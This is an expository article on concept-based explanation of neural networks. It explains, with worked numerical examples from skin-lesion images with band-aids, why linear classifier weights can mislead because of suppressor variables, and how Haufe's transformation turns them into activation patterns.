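# Linear classifier weights and activation patterns in concept-based explanation of neural networks

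## Concept directions and the linear classifiers that estimate them

Concept-based explanation methods describe the inside of a neural network using concepts people already know, such as stripes, smiles or truthfulness, whereas an older kind of explanation marks the pixels that mattered for a decision. Most concept-based methods represent each concept as a vector, a list of numbers that defines a direction in the space of the network's internal values. Analysts usually take this vector from the weights of a linear classifier trained to recognise the concept.

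A linear classifier's weights are chosen to tell examples apart, so they do not necessarily show how the concept appears in the network. Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction for brain recordings in 2014 and gave a formula that converts classifier weights into what they called an activation pattern. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applied the argument to concepts in neural networks.

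One of their test cases, band-aids in images of skin lesions, will serve as a running example. The training set of the ISIC 2019 challenge on skin cancer detection contains 25,331 close-up images of skin conditions, according to *ICON decomposition* (2026). Some of them show a colourful band-aid next to the lesion. These band-aids occur only in the largest class, melanocytic nevus, which is benign, and *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) warns that a network that treats them as a sign of harmlessness may miss cancers. In a two-class version of the ISIC data, half of the non-cancerous images contain such a band-aid, and *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports that standard networks come to depend on it and lose accuracy on harmless lesions without one. To find out whether a particular network does this, an analyst first has to identify how its activations represent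 "band-aid".

### From an input to an activation

Each layer of a neural network computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. The vector of numbers that one layer produces for one input is the activation, written a, and its entries are the features. In an image network, a layer often produces a grid with several numbers (channels) at each position. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) flattens the grid into one long vector, so a 7 by 7 grid with 512 channels would give an activation with 25,088 features.

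A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces a separate vector for each token. Text therefore requires the extra step of reducing these vectors to one. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) treats how to do this as a design choice in its own right. A common method is to keep the vector at only one position. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), for example, uses the vector at the last token before the model gives its answer.

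How well a classifier recognises a concept can also depend on the layer. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers could recognise colours from the activations of every layer they tried, while their accuracy on objects and people rose towards the later layers. Pahde and colleagues accordingly expect a concept like the band-aid to be represented closer to the output. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining Explainability* that the non-linear functions between layers generally prevent any single vector in a later layer from having the same effect, for all inputs, as a given vector in an earlier one.

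### What it means for a concept to have a direction

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has only two features. Four photographs without a band-aid give these activations:

(1, 1), (3, 1), (3, 3), (5, 3)

Now someone pastes a band-aid into each of the four and changes nothing else. The activations become:

(4, 1), (6, 1), (6, 3), (8, 3)

Each of them has moved by (3, 0). The concept direction is the direction in which activations move when the concept is added to the input and all else stays the same. Here it runs along the first feature.

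Pahde and colleagues obtain reference directions for real networks by cutting band-aids out of some ISIC images, pasting them onto others, and subtracting the activation of the untouched image from that of the altered one. This difference varies from image to image, so each image has its own reference direction, and agreement with these directions has to be averaged over the images.

The assumption that a single direction can represent a concept is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) states it as the claim that networks represent high-level concepts as one-dimensional directions, but notes that researchers have also found features that are not one-dimensional. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations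 they treat as the same. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) gives two conditions that must hold for practical work: a flat boundary can separate the activations of different concepts, and the activations of one concept are similar enough for one vector to capture most of its meaning. He adds that researchers check the second condition less often.

A network may also represent more concepts than a layer has features. A space with n features has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for very many nearly perpendicular ones, and the superposition hypothesis proposes that networks use these to represent the additional concepts. If so, concepts overlap a little in the features they use, and the band-aid concept will rarely have a feature to itself.

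### The quantities involved

The mean activation of a group is calculated by averaging each feature separately. It is (6, 2) for the four photographs with a band-aid and (3, 2) for the four without one. Subtracting the second from the first gives the difference of means, (3, 0). This exactly matches the concept direction because both groups contain the same four photographs, apart from the band-aid. In an ordinary dataset the groups contain different photographs, so the difference of means also includes any other average difference between them.

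Covariance measures how two features vary together. It is the average, over all photographs, of the product of the two features' differences from their means. Among the photographs without a band-aid, the differences are (−2, −1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (2, 1), so the products are 2, 0, 0 and 2, and the covariance is 1. A positive covariance means that the features tend to rise together. This could happen if the second feature follows the brightness of the photograph and brightness also raises the first. The covariance matrix Σ contains the covariance of every pair of features, with each feature's own variance (here 2 and 1) on the diagonal.

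The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. A linear classifier takes the dot product of its weight vector w with the activation, adds a constant b, and predicts that the concept is present if the total is above zero. With w = (1, −1) and b = −2.5, the activation (4, 1) gives 4 − 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the classifier predicts a band-aid. The activations that give a total of zero form the decision boundary. With two features the boundary is a line, and with thousands it is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent of a line in many dimensions. The weight vector is perpendicular to the decision boundary.

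Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). The cosine similarity between (1, −1) and (3, 0) is 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen input with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen input without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If the first feature alone is the score, the photographs with a band-aid score 4, 6, 6 and 8, and those without score 1, 3, 3 and 5. The photograph with a band-aid scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

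### The standard recipe

Linear classifiers came into this field as measuring instruments. Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), trained them on the activations of successive layers and observed that the classes became easier to separate with depth. Such a classifier is a probe. Kim and colleagues replaced the network's own classes with any concept for which a person can supply examples, and they kept the weights. For the band-aid, their recipe runs as follows:

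1. Collect photographs that show a band-aid and photographs that do not.
2. Run all of them through the trained network, which stays as it is, and record the activation of each at one chosen layer.
3. Give each activation a concept label t, +1 with a band-aid and −1 without, and fit a linear classifier that predicts t from a.
4. Keep the weight vector w as the concept activation vector, or CAV.

Engineers use the term "filter" for a weight vector that extracts a signal from a set of measurements, so a CAV produced by this method is a filter-CAV. *α-TCAV* (2026) still describes a CAV as the vector perpendicular to the separating hyperplane, pointing towards the concept.

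The recipe is appealing largely because it has few requirements. The concept need not be among the labels the network was trained on, and in one experiment on the class "dumbbell" Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept, found with an image search engine. The negative examples should be chosen more carefully than they often are. Kim and colleagues mostly used random images, but for finer distinctions they used related concepts as negatives, such as dots and meshes for stripes. In the skin example the negatives should be other photographs of lesions, because a classifier trained against random holiday pictures could succeed just by recognising skin.

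### Which classifier, and how much it settles

Several kinds of linear classifier can be used in step 3. Pahde and colleagues consider four, and describe the support vector machine (SVM) as the most common choice for CAVs. All four choose w and b, but each minimises a different quantity over the training examples. The analyst sets the number λ, which controls how strongly large weights are penalised.

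| Classifier | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine | the average of max(0, 1 − t(w·a + b)), plus λ times the length of w |
| Logistic regression | the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label |
| Ridge regression | the average of (t − w·a − b)², plus λ times the length of w |
| Lasso regression | the average of (t − w·a − b)², plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights |

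Examples that lie on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin do not affect the SVM's weights. Logistic regression converts w·a + b into a probability between 0 and 1, and analysts often add a penalty on its weights too. Ridge and lasso regression predict the labels as numbers, and the lasso penalty makes many weights exactly zero.

With thousands of features and perhaps a hundred examples, many different sets of weights can fit the data. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted logistic regression without a penalty to activations from ResNet50, a widely used image network, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each of 148 concepts. For every concept, a hyperplane separated the training images perfectly. When that happens, the fit can keep improving as the weights grow without limit, so only their direction can be interpreted, not their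 size. The direction also depends on the fitting algorithm. Plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards the solution of an SVM, whereas Adam, another common algorithm, arrives at noticeably different weights.

Accuracy is lower on new images. Nicolson and colleagues give 80 to 95% as typical, and the 148 classifiers of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues averaged 81%. Many authors cite such figures as evidence that a CAV is good, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how strong that evidence is. For each concept, such as "horse", they collected images without a horse that the classifier had wrongly accepted. They then trained a second classifier to distinguish these false positives from other horse-free images. The second classifiers were trained without any images of their concepts, yet they averaged 74% accuracy at telling images with the concept from images without it. The weight vectors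 of the first and second classifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The experiment covers one layer of one network, but it shows that respectable accuracy can come largely from things that accompany a concept.

### Detecting a concept and locating its direction

The recipe for a concept activation vector (CAV) merges two questions. The first is which vector best detects the concept, so that its dot product with an activation separates inputs that have the concept from inputs that lack it. The second is which direction the activations move in when the concept appears. Kim and colleagues introduce a CAV as a vector in the direction of the activations of the concept's examples, which concerns the second question, but in the next sentence they derive it from a decision boundary, which concerns the first. As one check, they ranked images by the cosine similarity between each image's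 activations and a CAV. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came at the top. This suggests that the CAV detects the concept, but a vector could pass the test and still point in a somewhat different direction from the one in which the activations move when the concept appears.

For the eight invented activations, the direction that best separates the two groups differs from the concept direction. An SVM that leaves the widest possible gap between the groups has weights in the direction (1, −1), since subtracting the second feature cancels the brightness that also affects the first. Photographs with a band-aid then score 3, 5, 3 and 5, those without score 0, 2, 0 and 2, and the AUC is 1. The concept direction (1, 0) gives an AUC of 0.94. But (1, −1) is 45 degrees away from the change that a band-aid makes to the activations. It wrongly implies that a band-aid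 lowers the second feature, which does not change. Pahde and colleagues therefore score every CAV by both its AUC and its cosine similarity to the paired differences.

Researchers who study language models make a similar distinction. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues formalised the linear representation hypothesis in 2024 with two complementary definitions. One is connected to probing and the other to steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes predictive from causal uses of a direction.

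An analyst needs to detect a concept to flag the photographs that contain a band-aid, or to build a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which converts activations into concept scores and classifies from those. The direction in which activations change with the concept matters for steering, for model correction, which trains a network to stop relying on the band-aid, and for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which checks whether a small step along the CAV would raise the score of a class.

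## Why classifiers put weight on features that carry no concept

In the band-aid example, the classifier put weight on a feature that a band-aid does not change, because that feature helped cancel the effect of brightness. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), the manuscript of the 2014 paper on brain recordings, starts with a simpler case of the same kind. Its measurements come from electrodes and brain scanners, but the same mathematics applies to the features of a network layer.

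### A distractor that a second feature cancels

Suppose an electrode picks up a signal s, which is +1 in one experimental condition and −1 in the other. It also picks up a much stronger distractor d, such as the heartbeat. A second electrode picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The first reading alone is a poor guide to the condition. If s = +1 and d = −4, then x₁ is −3, and if s = −1 and d = 6, then x₁ is 5, so x₁ is higher when s is lower. The second reading contains no signal, but x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly for any value of d, so the best weights are (1, −1). Someone who took the size of a weight as a measure of signal would wrongly conclude that both electrodes record the signal equally strongly.

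### Two overlapping groups, worked through

Distractors rarely cancel so neatly. In the second example of Haufe and colleagues, each class forms a Gaussian cloud of points, dense in the middle and thinner towards the edges. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the difference of means, written Δ below, is (3, 0). Both clouds have the same shape, which the within-class covariance matrix describes. Its entries come from the examples of one class at a time, so the distance between the classes does not affect them. With a semicolon between the rows, it is

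Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The second feature has the same mean and the same spread in both classes, so its value says nothing about the label.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method for separating two groups, finds its weights by multiplying Δ by the inverse of Σ. To invert a two-by-two matrix, swap the two diagonal entries, change the sign of the other two, and divide everything by the determinant. The determinant here is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.063, which gives

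Σ⁻¹ = [2.38, 4.76; 4.76, 16.19]

w = Σ⁻¹Δ = (3 × 2.38, 3 × 4.76) = (7.14, 14.29)

The classification depends only on the direction of the weight vector, which is (1, 2). The second feature, which has no information about the label, therefore gets twice the weight of the first, which has all of it.

The covariance matrix shows that the two features tend to move in opposite directions within each class. When x₂ is one unit above its mean, x₁ is on average 0.30/0.15 = 2 units below its mean. The best linear estimate of the noise in x₁ is therefore −2x₂, and subtracting it from x₁ leaves x₁ + 2x₂. The weight on x₂ is large because the shared noise appears in x₂ on a small scale, so the classifier has to amplify x₂ to cancel the noise in x₁.

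Within a class, the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has variance 1.02w₁² − 0.60w₁w₂ + 0.15w₂². Using x₁ + 2x₂ instead of x₁ alone reduces this variance from 1.02 to 1.02 − 1.20 + 0.60 = 0.42, while the class means of the score stay at 1.5 and −1.5.

Haufe and colleagues report how strongly each score correlates with the label. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations and runs from −1 to 1. With labels of +1 and −1 and classes of equal size, the covariance between the label and x₁ is 1.5, the label's standard deviation is 1, and the variance of x₁ over both classes together is 1.5² + 1.02 = 3.27. The table's last column gives the share of examples on the wrong side of a threshold at zero.

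| Score | Variance within a class | Correlation with the label, calculated | Correlation, as reported | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.02 | 1.5/√3.27 = 0.83 | 0.83 | 6.9% |
| x₂ | 0.15 | 0 | 0.04 | 50% |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.42 | 1.5/√2.67 = 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.0% |

The calculated values match the reported ones except for x₂, where the reported 0.04 is presumably chance variation in a finite sample.

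### The general rule

The formula w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ, where ∝ means "is proportional to", holds for any number of features. It follows from the goal of LDA, which is to make the gap between the classes large relative to the spread within them. The gap between the two mean scores is w·Δ, and the variance of the score within a class is w·(Σw), where each entry of Σw is the dot product of one row of Σ with w.

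A longer w widens the gap and the spread by the same factor, so we can fix the gap at 1 and look for the w with the smallest variance. Adding a small step u to this best w changes the gap by u·Δ and the variance by about 2u·(Σw). If some step changed the variance but not the gap, then either that step or its opposite would lower the variance, and w would not be the best vector. Every u at right angles to Δ must therefore also be at right angles to Σw, so Σw is a multiple of Δ. Multiplying both by Σ⁻¹ gives the rule.

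This requires Σ to be invertible. Some formulas use the covariance of the whole dataset instead of the within-class covariance, which makes w shorter but does not change its direction. Since Σw ∝ Δ, multiplying w by Σ recovers the direction of the difference of means. In the second example this gives (1, 0), the activation pattern derived in the next section.

For Gaussian classes with equal covariance matrices, no classifier makes fewer errors on average than LDA. Ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression with λ set to zero, finds the same direction as LDA. Logistic regression and the support vector machine minimise other quantities, but they also benefit from cancelling noise. Haufe and colleagues treat LDA as representative of all methods that compute a label from the data.

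Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the formula for any two features of which only the first differs between the classes. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the features' standard deviations within a class, and c the correlation between them. Then

w₂/w₁ = −c σ₁/σ₂

In the second example, c is −0.77 and σ₁/σ₂ is 2.61, so the ratio is 2. The weight on the empty feature is zero only if c is zero, meaning the two features do not vary together. Otherwise, it grows without limit relative to the other weight as σ₂ shrinks.

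### Turning away from the noisiest directions

With thousands of features, the inverse matrix is too large to follow entry by entry, so it is easier to describe the calculation using directions. Every covariance matrix has a set of mutually perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and the data's components along them are uncorrelated. The variance along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue. Multiplying Δ by Σ⁻¹ divides Δ's component along each eigenvector by the variance in that direction.

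In the second example, the noisiest direction is (0.95, −0.30), with a variance of 1.11, and the quietest is (0.30, 0.95), with a variance of 0.057. The difference of means, Δ, has a component of 2.86 along the noisy direction and 0.89 along the quiet one. Dividing each component by the variance in its direction gives about 2.6 and 16. Δ lies only 17 degrees from the noisiest direction, but the filter lies 81 degrees from that direction and 63 degrees from Δ.

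Haufe and colleagues describe this as a compromise between amplifying the signal and suppressing everything else. To amplify the signal, the filter should point in the direction in which the signal changes the data, but to suppress noise, it should be as close to perpendicular as possible to the strongest noise sources. Unless the noise is already perpendicular to the signal, each weight reflects both requirements, and it is impossible to tell from the weight alone how much each contributes.

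When there are two features and a single distractor is the only disturbance, the weights must be perpendicular to the distractor, whatever the direction of the signal. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) considers a signal along (1, 0) and a distractor along (1, 1), for which linear regression gives the weights (1, −1). If the distractor changes to (1, 2), the weights become (1, −0.5). If the distractor stays at (1, 1) and the signal changes to (1, 0.5), the weights become (2, −2), which is longer than (1, −1) but points the same way. Two concepts that move the activations in different directions can therefore have weights that point in exactly the same direction.

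In the opposite case, the noise has the same variance in every direction, so Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and w points along Δ. No choice of weights can cancel this noise, because no feature contains any information about the noise in another. The weights (1, 2) would here mean that the concept raises the second feature twice as much as the first, but in the example of the two clouds they go with a concept that doesn't change the second feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that nobody can interpret even a simple linear model without knowing how its input features depend on one another.

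### Three ways to misread a weight

The two examples above show only one kind of mistake, a substantial weight on a feature without signal. The table below shows two other kinds. In every row, both features have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 within each class, and the concept raises the first feature by 2. The rows differ only in the concept's effect on the second feature. The weights are calculated from w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ and scaled so that the first is 1.

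| Effect of the concept on feature 2 | Weights | What the weight on feature 2 seems to mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.50) | The concept lowers the feature |
| +0.5 | (1, −0.29) | The concept lowers the feature |
| +1 | (1, 0) | The concept has no effect on the feature |
| +2 | (1, 1) | The concept raises the feature |

Only the last row leads to the right conclusion. In the second row, the weight has the wrong sign. The concept raises the feature, but using the feature to cancel noise improves the classification more than counting it as evidence. In the third row, these two uses balance exactly, so the weight is zero even though the concept clearly changes the feature. According to Haufe and colleagues, one can construct cases where most of the relevant features have zero weight, or where a large weight has the opposite sign to the signal's true effect on that feature.

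The third example concerns time instead of place. A researcher records brain activity before and after a stimulus and trains a classifier to distinguish these recordings from others made without a stimulus. The rise in activity after the stimulus is a good clue, so the classifier subtracts the earlier measurement from the later one and gives both a large weight. Taken at face value, the weights would imply that the brain reacted before the stimulus.

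The errors can cause harm when someone acts on the weights. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses them to decide which brain tissue to remove. The surgeon could cut healthy tissue and miss the tissue that should be removed. Similarly, someone editing a network could change features that have nothing to do with band-aids and leave the relevant ones as they are.

A classifier can put weight on an empty feature even when training works correctly. In the second example, the weights (1, 2) are the best possible, and setting the second weight to zero so that the filter matches the concept direction would raise the error rate from 1.0% to 6.9%. A better optimiser would not change the weights, because least squares has a single best solution here and any sound algorithm will find it. More data would bring the estimated weights closer to (1, 2), so a statistical test would reject a weight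 of zero on the empty feature with greater confidence. Penalties on the weights change the filter but do not remove the problem, as the next section explains.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the label by itself, but it is statistically related to a feature that does, and a model can use it to predict better. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) attributes the term to Conger (1974) and Friedman and Wall (2005).

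*Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a reading that is ordinary at 75 may be a warning sign at 30. A model predicts the disease better if it corrects each reading for the patient's age. If normal pressure rises with age, a linear model makes this correction through a negative weight on age. A doctor who took that weight at face value would think that growing older protects against the disease. The same paper suggests that in photographs, lighting, weather or an object covering part of the scene could act as suppressors. Brightness is a suppressor in the band-aid example, as long as the photographs with a band-aid are on average no brighter or darker than the others.

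A suppressor helps predict the label only when one also knows the feature it corrects. In the heartbeat example, knowing only that x₂ is 2 does not help predict s, and knowing only that x₁ is 3 leaves both values of s possible. But if x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 2, s must be +1, and if x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 4, s must be −1. Wilming and colleagues point out that multivariate methods exploit this conditional dependence, which anyone who checks the features one at a time will miss.

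They also distinguish suppressors from confounders, which influence both the label and another feature. If one clinic used brighter lamps and applied more band-aids, the clinic would be a confounder, and photographs with band-aids would tend to be brighter. A classifier that relied on this difference could fail on photographs from elsewhere. When brightness is a suppressor, using it makes the classifier more accurate, at least while brightness keeps affecting both features in the same way. The weight on the brightness feature may look the same in either case.

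### How the units change the weights

Weights also depend on the scale of each feature, independently of any noise the features share. Suppose we multiply x₁ in the second example by 1,000, as if converting metres to millimetres. The difference of means grows from (3, 0) to (3,000, 0). Without a penalty on the weights, the classifier still makes exactly the same predictions, so the weight on x₁ shrinks to a thousandth of its old value. The direction of the weights changes from (1, 2) to (1, 2,000).

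The concept still moves the activations only along the first feature, but much farther than before. The angle between the filter and that movement has grown from 63 degrees to within a tenth of a degree of 90. Multiplying x₂ by 1,000 instead would give a filter of (1, 0.002), which almost coincides with the concept direction. The choice of units can therefore make the filter look nearly perfect or almost entirely wrong without changing the classifier's accuracy.

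Pahde and colleagues prove the same inverse relation for logistic regression and demonstrate it on simulated activations. The relation matters for real networks because the features of a layer have no common unit, and some vary far more than others. The usual remedy is to rescale every feature to the same variance before training. Pahde and colleagues say researchers commonly skip this step when they compute CAVs. Rescaling solves only part of the problem, because the features remain correlated. If both features in the second example have a within-class variance of 1, the weights are (1, 0.77), and the filter is still 37 degrees from the concept direction.

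### More features than examples

Each example so far has had one best weight vector, but when a layer has more features than training examples, many weight vectors fit equally well. For example, suppose a layer has three features and there are only two training examples, (1, 1, 0) with the concept and (−1, −1, 0) without it. The weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 7) all give the first example a score of 1 and the second a score of −1. The third feature is 0 in both examples, so its weight doesn't affect the scores and could be any number.

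The same thing happens on a larger scale with CAVs. A hundred photographs passed through a layer with 25,088 features give a hundred points, which differ from one another along at most 99 independent directions. The weight vector can change in at least 24,989 other directions without affecting the training results, because any such change shifts all scores equally and adjusting the constant b cancels the shift. In this case the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the LDA formula does not determine a solution. This explains why Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the direction of the weights depended on the fitting algorithm.

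Something other than the data has to settle the choice, such as the starting values, the algorithm or a penalty. Pahde and colleagues found that with few examples, filter-CAVs were sensitive to the random seed and the strength of the penalty. A lasso penalty can make the result look more definite than it is. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe two voxels (the small volumes of tissue that a brain scanner measures) with the same signal. The lasso may arbitrarily choose one and give the other a weight of zero, although the second is just as informative.

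More examples usually reduce this ambiguity, unless some features are exact copies of others, but they do not reduce the weight on a suppressor. If several classifiers trained on different samples have similar weights, an analyst can therefore rule out the ambiguity but not the presence of suppressors.

### What a nonzero weight does show

A weight measures what a feature adds to a prediction when all the other features are already available. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe this as the feature's contribution in the context of the rest of the model. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) defines a feature as relevant for decoding if it statistically depends on the label given all the other features. A weight reliably different from zero is evidence of this relevance, provided that the data determine the weights.

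A feature with a nonzero weight may carry the signal itself, or it may only help remove noise from other features that do. Haufe and colleagues show that if both weights of a two-feature classifier are nonzero, one can infer only that at least one of the features contains the signal. A feature with zero weight may still contain the signal, because it may just repeat what other features provide, as when the concept changes one feature and that feature changes another.

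Comparing each feature's weight with its difference of means narrows down the feature's possible roles. A feature with a nonzero weight and no difference of means is probably a suppressor. Weichwald and colleagues say that such features provide context, which they regard as useful information that examining one feature at a time would not reveal. A feature with a clear difference of means and a weight of zero responds to the concept, or to something that accompanies it, but adds nothing once the other features are known.

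The question also matters outside brain research. *Explainable AI needs formalization* considers a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be treating sex as evidence about an applicant's work performance. Or it may be using sex to remove a difference between men and women from another feature, so that its final score depends less on sex. The weight alone cannot show which, and neither can deleting the attribute to see whether accuracy falls. In the two-cloud example, deleting x₂ leads to nearly seven times as many wrong predictions, although x₂ has the same distribution in both classes.

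## How weights are transformed into an activation pattern

The covariance matrix contains the information needed to tell whether a weight reflects the concept or only cancels a distractor. Haufe and colleagues proved that multiplying a filter by this matrix gives a pattern, the vector that describes the strength and sign of a signal in each feature.

### Forward and backward models

A forward model describes how signals give rise to the data:

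x = As + ε

In this equation, x is a vector of measurements, which for a network is the activation of one layer. The vector s lists the signals, such as whether a photograph shows a band-aid, and each column of the matrix A is the pattern of one signal. Everything else goes into ε, which Haufe and colleagues call noise, although it includes any brain process they are not studying. In a network, it would include all other concepts.

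The two-cloud example fits this form with the label t as the only signal: x = (1.5, 0)t + ε. Changing t from −1 to +1 moves the average activation by (3, 0), which is the difference between the clouds' means.

A backward model goes from the data to the signals:

ŝ = Wᵀx

Each column of W is a filter. The symbol ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of W, so each entry of ŝ is the dot product of one filter with x. The hat marks ŝ as an estimate of the signal. A linear classifier is a backward model with a single filter, and its ŝ is w·x, the score without the constant b.

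A filter multiplies the data to give a signal, while a pattern multiplies a signal to give its contribution to the data. The two are easy to confuse because both have one entry per feature. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, point out that a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of components, contains both kinds of vector. Its encoder calculates how strongly each component is present, so the encoder's vectors act as filters. Its decoder adds the components together to rebuild the activation, so the decoder's vectors act as patterns. The two sets are the same only if the dictionary's vectors are all perpendicular to one another.

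Whether a model is forward or backward depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Haufe and colleagues mention optogenetics, in which an experimenter controls brain cells with light and observes the resulting behaviour. The behaviour is then the data, and interpreting the weights requires a forward model of it. The same would apply when a researcher alters a network's activations and records its answers.

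### The theorem and its proof

If there are as many independent filters as features, W is square and invertible. The data are then exactly x = W⁻ᵀŝ, where W⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse, and the columns of W⁻ᵀ are the patterns. A classifier, however, extracts one signal from thousands of features, so its W has no inverse.

For this general case, Haufe and colleagues look for a forward model of the extracted signals, x = Aŝ + ε, in which the noise ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. They take all means to be zero, which one can arrange by subtracting them, and require that no extracted signal is a weighted sum of the others. Their theorem states that exactly one such model exists, and that its patterns are

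A = ΣₓWΣₛ⁻¹

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations over the whole dataset, with both classes together, and Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the extracted signals.

Haufe and colleagues prove this by first showing that WᵀA is the identity matrix. A shorter proof calculates the covariance of every feature with every extracted signal, Cov(x, ŝ), in two ways:

1. In the backward model, each signal is a weighted sum of features. Its covariance with a feature is therefore the same weighted sum of covariances between features, which gives Cov(x, ŝ) = ΣₓW.
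2. In the forward model, Cov(x, ŝ) = AΣₛ + Cov(ε, ŝ). The last term is zero by assumption, so Cov(x, ŝ) = AΣₛ.
3. The two results must be equal, so AΣₛ = ΣₓW. Since no extracted signal is a weighted sum of the others, Σₛ has an inverse, and multiplying by it on the right gives the formula. No other A is possible.
4. It remains to show that a suitable model exists. Take A from the formula and define ε as x − Aŝ. Then Cov(ε, ŝ) = ΣₓW − AΣₛ = 0, as required.

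Step 4 shows that no dataset can violate the noise assumption, which only specifies how to divide the data into a part that varies with ŝ and a remainder that does not. The theorem does not guarantee that ŝ is the signal the researcher intended to extract, and Haufe and colleagues stress that the patterns are only as correct as the extracted signals.

### The pattern of a single classifier

With one signal, W has a single column w, and Σₛ is just the variance of the score, w·(Σₓw). A also has a single column. The letter a already stands for an activation, so we can call this column p:

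p = Σₓw / (w·Σₓw)

Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives w·p = 1. Adding p to an activation therefore raises the classifier's score by 1. The score does not depend on the remainder ε, because w·ε = w·x − (w·p)ŝ = ŝ − ŝ = 0.

In the example of the two clouds, the best classifier had the weights (1, 2), although only the first feature differs between the classes. The covariance matrix of the whole dataset is

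Σₓ = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

It differs from the within-class matrix only in its first entry, the variance of x₁ over both classes together. The calculation is then

Σₓw = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0)

w·Σₓw = 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67

p = (1, 0)

The large weight on the second feature has disappeared, and the pattern points in the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

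The condition w·p = 1 alone does not determine this vector, since (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.4) also satisfy it. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, the usual substitute when a matrix has no inverse, gives (0.2, 0.4), which points in the same direction as the filter. Haufe and colleagues warn that the pseudoinverse does not in general give the patterns.

A filter w and its pattern have the same direction only if w is an eigenvector of Σₓ. Haufe and colleagues say that one can interpret weights directly if the features are uncorrelated. But uncorrelated features guarantee only that the weights have the same signs and zeros as the pattern, because each entry of the pattern is then proportional to the weight times the feature's variance. The relative sizes match for every filter only if the variances are also equal.

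### Regressing the activations on the score

The same pattern comes out of a regression that runs in the opposite direction from the classifier. Suppose we predict one feature, xⱼ, from the score alone, as pⱼŝ. With all means at zero, the average squared error is

Var(xⱼ) − 2pⱼCov(xⱼ, ŝ) + pⱼ²Var(ŝ)

The mean squared error of a linear prediction of xⱼ from ŝ is smallest when the slope is Cov(xⱼ, ŝ)/Var(ŝ). The numerator is the jth entry of Σₓw and the denominator is w·Σₓw, so the slope equals pⱼ, the jth entry of p. Haufe and colleagues attribute this approach to a 2005 paper by Parra and colleagues.

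Fel and colleagues describe the filter as the result of one regression that uses all features together, and the pattern as the result of a separate one-variable regression for each feature. x₂ can have a nonzero weight in the joint regression because it corrects x₁, but its entry in the pattern is nonzero only if it varies with the score. Regression can also handle non-linear models, for which a formula like the theorem's exists only in special cases.

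### Equivalence with the difference of means

Ordinary least squares chooses the weights so that Σₓw = Cov(x, t), which gives w = Σₓ⁻¹Cov(x, t). Multiplying these weights by Σₓ simply undoes the inverse:

Σₓw = ΣₓΣₓ⁻¹Cov(x, t) = Cov(x, t)

Each feature therefore has the same covariance with the classifier's output as with the label. If a fraction q of the examples shows the concept and the labels are +1 and −1, the vector of these covariances is 2q(1 − q)Δ, where Δ is the difference between the class means. For classes of equal size it is Δ/2, and unequal sizes change only its length. LDA's weights point in the same direction, so its pattern is also proportional to Δ.

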